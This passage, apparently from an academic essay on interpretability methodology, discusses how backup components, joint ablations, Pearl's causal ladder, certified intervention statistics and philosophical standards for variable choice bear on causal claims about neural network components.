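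The middle layers of McGrath and colleagues' model left about 30 percent of the loss unrepaired, so measuring the logit would usually be narrow enough there. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides the important ones, though it can lead to misclassifying borderline ones. A narrower measure soon counts trivial influences as causes. The final rescaling depends on the whole activation, so ablating almost any component will move the logit slightly, and a measure that counts every such change makes nearly every component a cause. Even a well-chosen measure gives M a score of 1 when M contributed 4.

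Halpern handles pre-emption by holding part of the situation fixed. If we keep B at 0 while we ablate M, the logit falls by the full 4, which is M's direct effect. This resembles describing the bottle as shattered by Suzy's rock, but it isn't cheating, because researchers can calculate what each head adds to the logit. The direct effect can't replace the total effect, however. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because they work through later layers.

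Lewis's remedy was to look for a midpoint in the chain after the backup has dropped out, but in a network, whether this works depends on how we describe the midpoint. Once B has run, it can no longer respond, so removing M's contribution from the residual stream at that point lowers the logit by 4. The output therefore depends on this contribution, and the contribution depends on M. But suppose B is a perfect substitute and would write the same vector as M. If we describe the midpoint as "a signal of strength 4 for the right answer", it no longer depends on M, because B would have supplied the same signal without M. Directions and SAE features describe the residual stream by its content, not its source, so they would not show M's role here.

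Ablating M and B together lowers the logit by 4 however good the substitute is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes neuroscientists using the same strategy. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that prepares movements in mice, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. In effect, a joint ablation treats the two parts as one component. It shows that the pair matters but not which member raised the logit. We need the undisturbed run to determine that, and in that run B added nothing.

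Joint effects can also show whether there are backups. If two components can replace each other, ablating both has a larger effect than the two separate ablations combined. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite in a model of gene activity. Its redundancy ratio fell from 1.0 for single features to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway, so the joint effects were smaller than the sums. This is good evidence of overlapping effects, but not of hidden backups, which would push the ratio above 1.

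*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a similar pattern within its groups of 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, and the researchers patched in activations from the first step. Patching a subset of neurons together typically had about 80 percent of the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers chose the neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so a pair of perfect backups would probably have been left out.

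The same problem affects any search that begins with single components, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests adding components to a set step by step, or ablating the causes already found to see which components take over. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when several routes do the same job, a pruning method has to select which to keep. Small differences between inputs can then lead the method to different circuits for the same computation.

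Denoising avoids some of this. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that it can recover every part that would be enough by itself. That result covers overdetermination, where every part is active. With M and B, denoising finds only M, because B's clean value is 0 and restoring it has no effect. This matches the ordinary judgment that Suzy broke the window and Billy didn't, even if B is a perfect substitute for M. But denoising doesn't reveal B, so a researcher who wants to predict what happens when M fails still has to ablate M and observe the later heads.

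## Standards for choosing a description and reporting a causal claim

The claim an experiment is meant to support determines whether a researcher should ablate a head alone, ablate it together with its backup, or restore its clean value. The choice between neurons, directions and features also depends on that claim. Work on methodology offers rules for matching claims to experiments, and philosophers have proposed standards for choosing the variables in a causal claim. These standards exclude some descriptions, but they don't always favor the same one.

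### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has separate rungs for observation, intervention and counterfactual reasoning. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the rungs are:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
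| Intervention: overwriting the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner illustrate the limits of observation with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word the letters spelled from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent that word.

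The gap between the second and third rungs is harder to see because an average effect can hide what happens on individual prompts. If a patch makes a model refuse 50 requests it had accepted and accept 50 it had refused, the refusal rate stays the same even though all 100 answers have changed.

Joshi and colleagues think that claims about a single prompt also need more than a patch. To work out what a model would have said about the Eiffel Tower if its layer-5 activation had come from the Colosseum prompt, they follow Pearl's three steps:

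1. Infer from the actual run whatever unrecorded factors led to the output "Paris".
2. Set the layer-5 activation to its Colosseum value.
3. Compute the output with those unrecorded factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second of the three steps in counterfactual reasoning, because the other two require a model of how the hidden variables interact. This seems too strict for their own example. The input and the intervention fully determine a network's output, so there are no other hidden factors to infer. Rerunning the same prompt with the specified activation (and the same random seed, if the model samples its words) produces the counterfactual output. Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

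Their argument is stronger for claims about features. "If the honesty feature had been absent on this prompt, the model would have lied" doesn't specify a complete activation. Someone has to decide what else at the site would have been different, and running the network can't settle that. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that claims about necessity require a model that specifies what is held fixed.

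They also measured how often papers claim more than their methods support. Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5 percent used language that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence, or 47 percent if phrases such as "the circuit" count only as names. These figures are rough because a language model made the original annotations under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent. The rules are also inconsistent, since the annotation guide treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's recommended checklist for researchers treats it as an observational one.

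### What would make features recoverable

A feature claim is easier to test if different researchers would find the same features. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it, perhaps up to some harmless ambiguity. Good reconstruction doesn't make an autoencoder's features identifiable, because one can mix the features together and have the decoder undo the mixing without changing the reconstruction. A preference for sparse features rules out many of these mixtures, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

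Further constraints can come from three places:

- **Interventions.** Data from before and after a change can separate explanations that otherwise fit equally well.
- **Natural variation.** Concepts may vary in different combinations across contexts or over time.
- **Assumptions about the features.** A researcher may assume that they are statistically independent, or that only a few change at once.

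The sparse shift autoencoder, which some of the same researchers developed, combines the last two. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change, except for their order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect patching results. Reordering features changes only their names, and rescaling them doesn't change any patch. Two researchers who recover the same features up to order and scale will therefore measure the same effect for each feature, though that effect may be small or zero. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, a method can recover a feature uniquely even if the model never uses it in its computation.

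### The population of interventions

Most claims about components rest on an average over many interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a researcher should state what that average covers. The proposal, from July 2026, writes the quantity of interest as

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. D and Π are the populations of inputs and interventions. Changing Π changes the claim, even if the network and the explanation stay the same.

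The statistical guarantee is a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, however often the researcher checks the results and whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the researcher keeps looking and stops at a favorable moment. The simpler of Asiaee's two methods adds and subtracts

b = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

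after n trials, with δ = 0.05 for a 95 percent guarantee.

One experiment uses a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. The proposed explanation is a smaller network with 256 units in that layer, made by merging neurons. In each trial, Asiaee takes two images and, for each of the 256 units, swaps the value from one image into the other with probability p. He then makes the corresponding change in the original network and checks whether the two networks still predict the same digit.

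With p = 0.1, which swaps about 26 units on average, the networks agreed in 98.4 percent of trials. After 9,849 trials, b is 0.034, so the lower limit is 0.984 − 0.034 = 0.950, and Asiaee can certify that agreement is at least 95 percent for this population. The second method, which gives narrower ranges when results vary little, needs 342 trials to certify the same claim and 93 to certify at least 90 percent.

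With p = 0.5, which swaps about 128 units, agreement was 55.9 percent. After 5,000 trials, b is 0.046, which gives a range of 51.3 to 60.5 percent. The explanation is the same for mild and severe swaps, but the certificate for mild swaps doesn't apply to severe ones.

The ranges also show when an apparent change of rank is unreliable. With 128 units, merging neurons scored 0.956 under mild swaps, and keeping the neurons that vary most scored 0.917. Under severe swaps, merging scored 0.483 and keeping the most variable neurons scored 0.493. That gap of 0.010 is much smaller than the uncertainty of 0.046, so the data don't establish that the order reversed.

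Asiaee says explicitly that the method estimates a stated quantity and doesn't show that the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. On the task with two names in GPT-2 Small, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads were all certified as recovering at least 90 percent of the behavior, so certification doesn't establish which one is the circuit. A contrived alignment map that passes every interchange intervention would do even better. The simpler method certifies any explanation that never fails at the 90 percent level in 889 trials.

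A further difficulty, which Asiaee doesn't discuss, is that the population defined by "swap each unit with probability 0.1" depends on what counts as a unit. Swapping a tenth of the merged units changes the original network differently from swapping a tenth of its neurons. Testing two descriptions with the same p may therefore involve different interventions, which may explain part of the difference between their scores.

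### Four standards applied to one activation

We can compare the standards for choosing a description using the small network from the worked calculation. Its activation (h1, h2) is (3, 1), one output is the logit difference y = h1 − h2, and another part of the network uses z = h1 + h2. Suppose the network answers "Paris" whenever y is above 0.

Proportionality is the idea that a cause should be specific enough for its effect, with no unnecessary detail. It goes back to a 1992 paper by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo considers it false that the target's scarlet color caused the peck, according to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021). *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) accepts that the scarlet color caused the peck. It follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating proportionality as a standard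 for good explanations, so extra detail makes an explanation worse without making the causal claim false.

By this standard, the network answers "Paris" because the difference h1 − h2 is above 0. "The difference is 2" is too specific, like "scarlet", and "the activation is (3, 1)" is more specific still. But if the effect being explained is the exact score of 2, "the difference is 2" has the right amount of detail. Proportionality can also favor empty explanations, such as "the activation was one that makes the network answer 'Paris'", which fits the effect perfectly in any network.

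One of Woodward's criteria for choosing a variable is that interventions on it have well-defined effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives total cholesterol as a variable that fails, because it combines a harmful kind of cholesterol with a protective one and the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. The total h1 + h2 has the same defect as a cause of y, since increasing it by 1 raises y by 1 if only h1 changes but lowers y by 1 if only h2 changes.

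The difference h1 − h2 has a well-defined effect on y but not on z. There are many ways to lower it from 2 to −1:

| Change | New activation | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower h1 by 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Raise h2 by 3 | (3, 4) | −1 | 7 |
| Lower h1 by 1.5 and raise h2 by 1.5 | (1.5, 2.5) | −1 | 4 |

All three have the same effect on y, but z falls from 4 in one case, rises in another and stays the same in the remaining one. The first two standards conflict here. Proportionality to y excludes the total as unnecessary detail, but if the description omits the total, an intervention on the difference has no definite effect on z.

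Woodward also prefers relationships that remain stable when background conditions change, and *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) combines this requirement with proportionality. Lowering h1 from 3 to 1 removes the answer "Paris" if h2 is 1 but not if h2 is −1. Lowering the difference to 0 or below always removes it. Stability thus favors the difference as an explanation of the answer. (Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables and later dropped the condition, a change that *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) discusses.)

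Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true way to divide a network. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in one explanation and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither level is the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to attention heads, neurons and more abstract, distributed parts of networks. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

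If the network computes neurons h1 and h2 separately, the difference between them explains the answer, but only their individual values explain why that difference is 2. A researcher tracing the computation backward needs the neuron description, even though it is less proportional to the answer. Williams and colleagues would consider the two explanations compatible, which seems right as long as the researcher names the effect each one explains.

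One standard is how useful the description is for a stated purpose. Someone who wants to change the answer to "Rome" without disturbing z should use the difference and the total, because the intervention in the third row of the table changes the difference and holds the total fixed. Someone who wants to find which neuron to retrain should use neurons.

Whether to remove or strengthen a feature can also depend on the purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare a study that removed information about language from text representations to improve searches across languages with one that strengthened it to control which language a model wrote in. In the second study, directions taken from the residual stream scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. But the selected settings used different layers, so the difference can't be attributed to the description alone.

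Joshi and colleagues add that some purposes need less precision than others. Steering a model may require finding only the right subspace for a concept, without determining which axes inside it are the real ones, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual features within that subspace.

Usefulness can conflict with the other standards because a method may work for reasons that apply only to the test. In the small network, for example, patching h1 and patching the difference are equally useful on prompts where h2 doesn't change, but give different results on other prompts. This supports Joshi and colleagues, who reply to purely practical standards that success on a test justifies broader conclusions only if we can rule out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

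### A procedure for testing stability

None of these works provides a test of whether a causal claim still holds when the component is described differently. The following procedure takes its requirements for an explicit claim, fixed test conditions and stated uncertainty from the checklists of Joshi and colleagues and of Asiaee, and adds a new comparison of descriptions.

1. State the claim and its contrast, such as "this component's having its clean value rather than its source value raised the logit difference".
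2. Fix the network, site, inputs, output measure and rule for choosing replacement values.
3. Before seeing any results, list the descriptions to compare and give a reason for each.
4. State a rule for deciding which part of each description corresponds to the component, and say what each patch will hold fixed.
5. Run the test under every description. If two descriptions always produce the same patch, count them once.
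6. Report every effect with its uncertainty, the range of effects, and any change of sign or rank.

The fourth step needs the most judgment because it requires finding a counterpart of the component in a description that may have no part quite like it. Matching parts by direction alone isn't enough, since parts with the same direction can have different readouts. In the last step, testing several descriptions makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error among the comparisons, so if the combined limit for five descriptions is 5 percent, each would get 1 percent.

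One claim about the small network is that the component along (1, 0) contributes more to the change in y than the other component does. Patching from (1, 2) into (3, 1) gives effects of −2 and −1 when the components are the neurons, and −3 and 0 when the second direction is (1, 1) instead. A researcher would report that the first component's effect ranges from −3 to −2, and that its sign and rank are the same in both descriptions.

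The benchmark results for Llama's simple multiple-choice questions show what such a report would add for a real model. There, the best-layer score for the answer's letter hardly depended on the description, while the score for its position depended on it much more. Someone who reported only the best description would hide this difference. (A strict test would also use the same layer for every description.)

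The main objection is that someone must choose which descriptions to list as justified. In the small network, the effect of the component along (1, 0) can be any number if we allow every partner. For example, pairing it with (−3, 1) reverses the effect's sign and rank. A researcher could make a claim look stable by listing only similar descriptions, and a critic could make almost any claim look fragile by adding a strange one. Unrestricted non-linear alignment maps would make this worse.

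Philosophers disagree about how far general principles can help in deciding which variables to use. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) holds that they usually won't single out one set but can still give reasons to defend some sets and criticize others. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) is more pessimistic. It argues that Woodward's account, as it then stood, lacked effective constraints on the choice of variables and so could not show that a more abstract explanation is ever the best one.

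The procedure makes this choice public but doesn't remove it. A critic can refute the claim of stability with one well-supported description that reverses the sign, but agreement among any number of descriptions can't prove the claim. The critic also has to give a reason for the new description. In the small network, the reason to use (1, 1) as the second direction is that changes along it don't affect y. There is no comparable reason to use (−3, 1) if y is the only output that matters. But if another part of the network used h1 + 3h2, changes along (−3, 1) wouldn't affect that part, and the critic would have a reason to use that direction.
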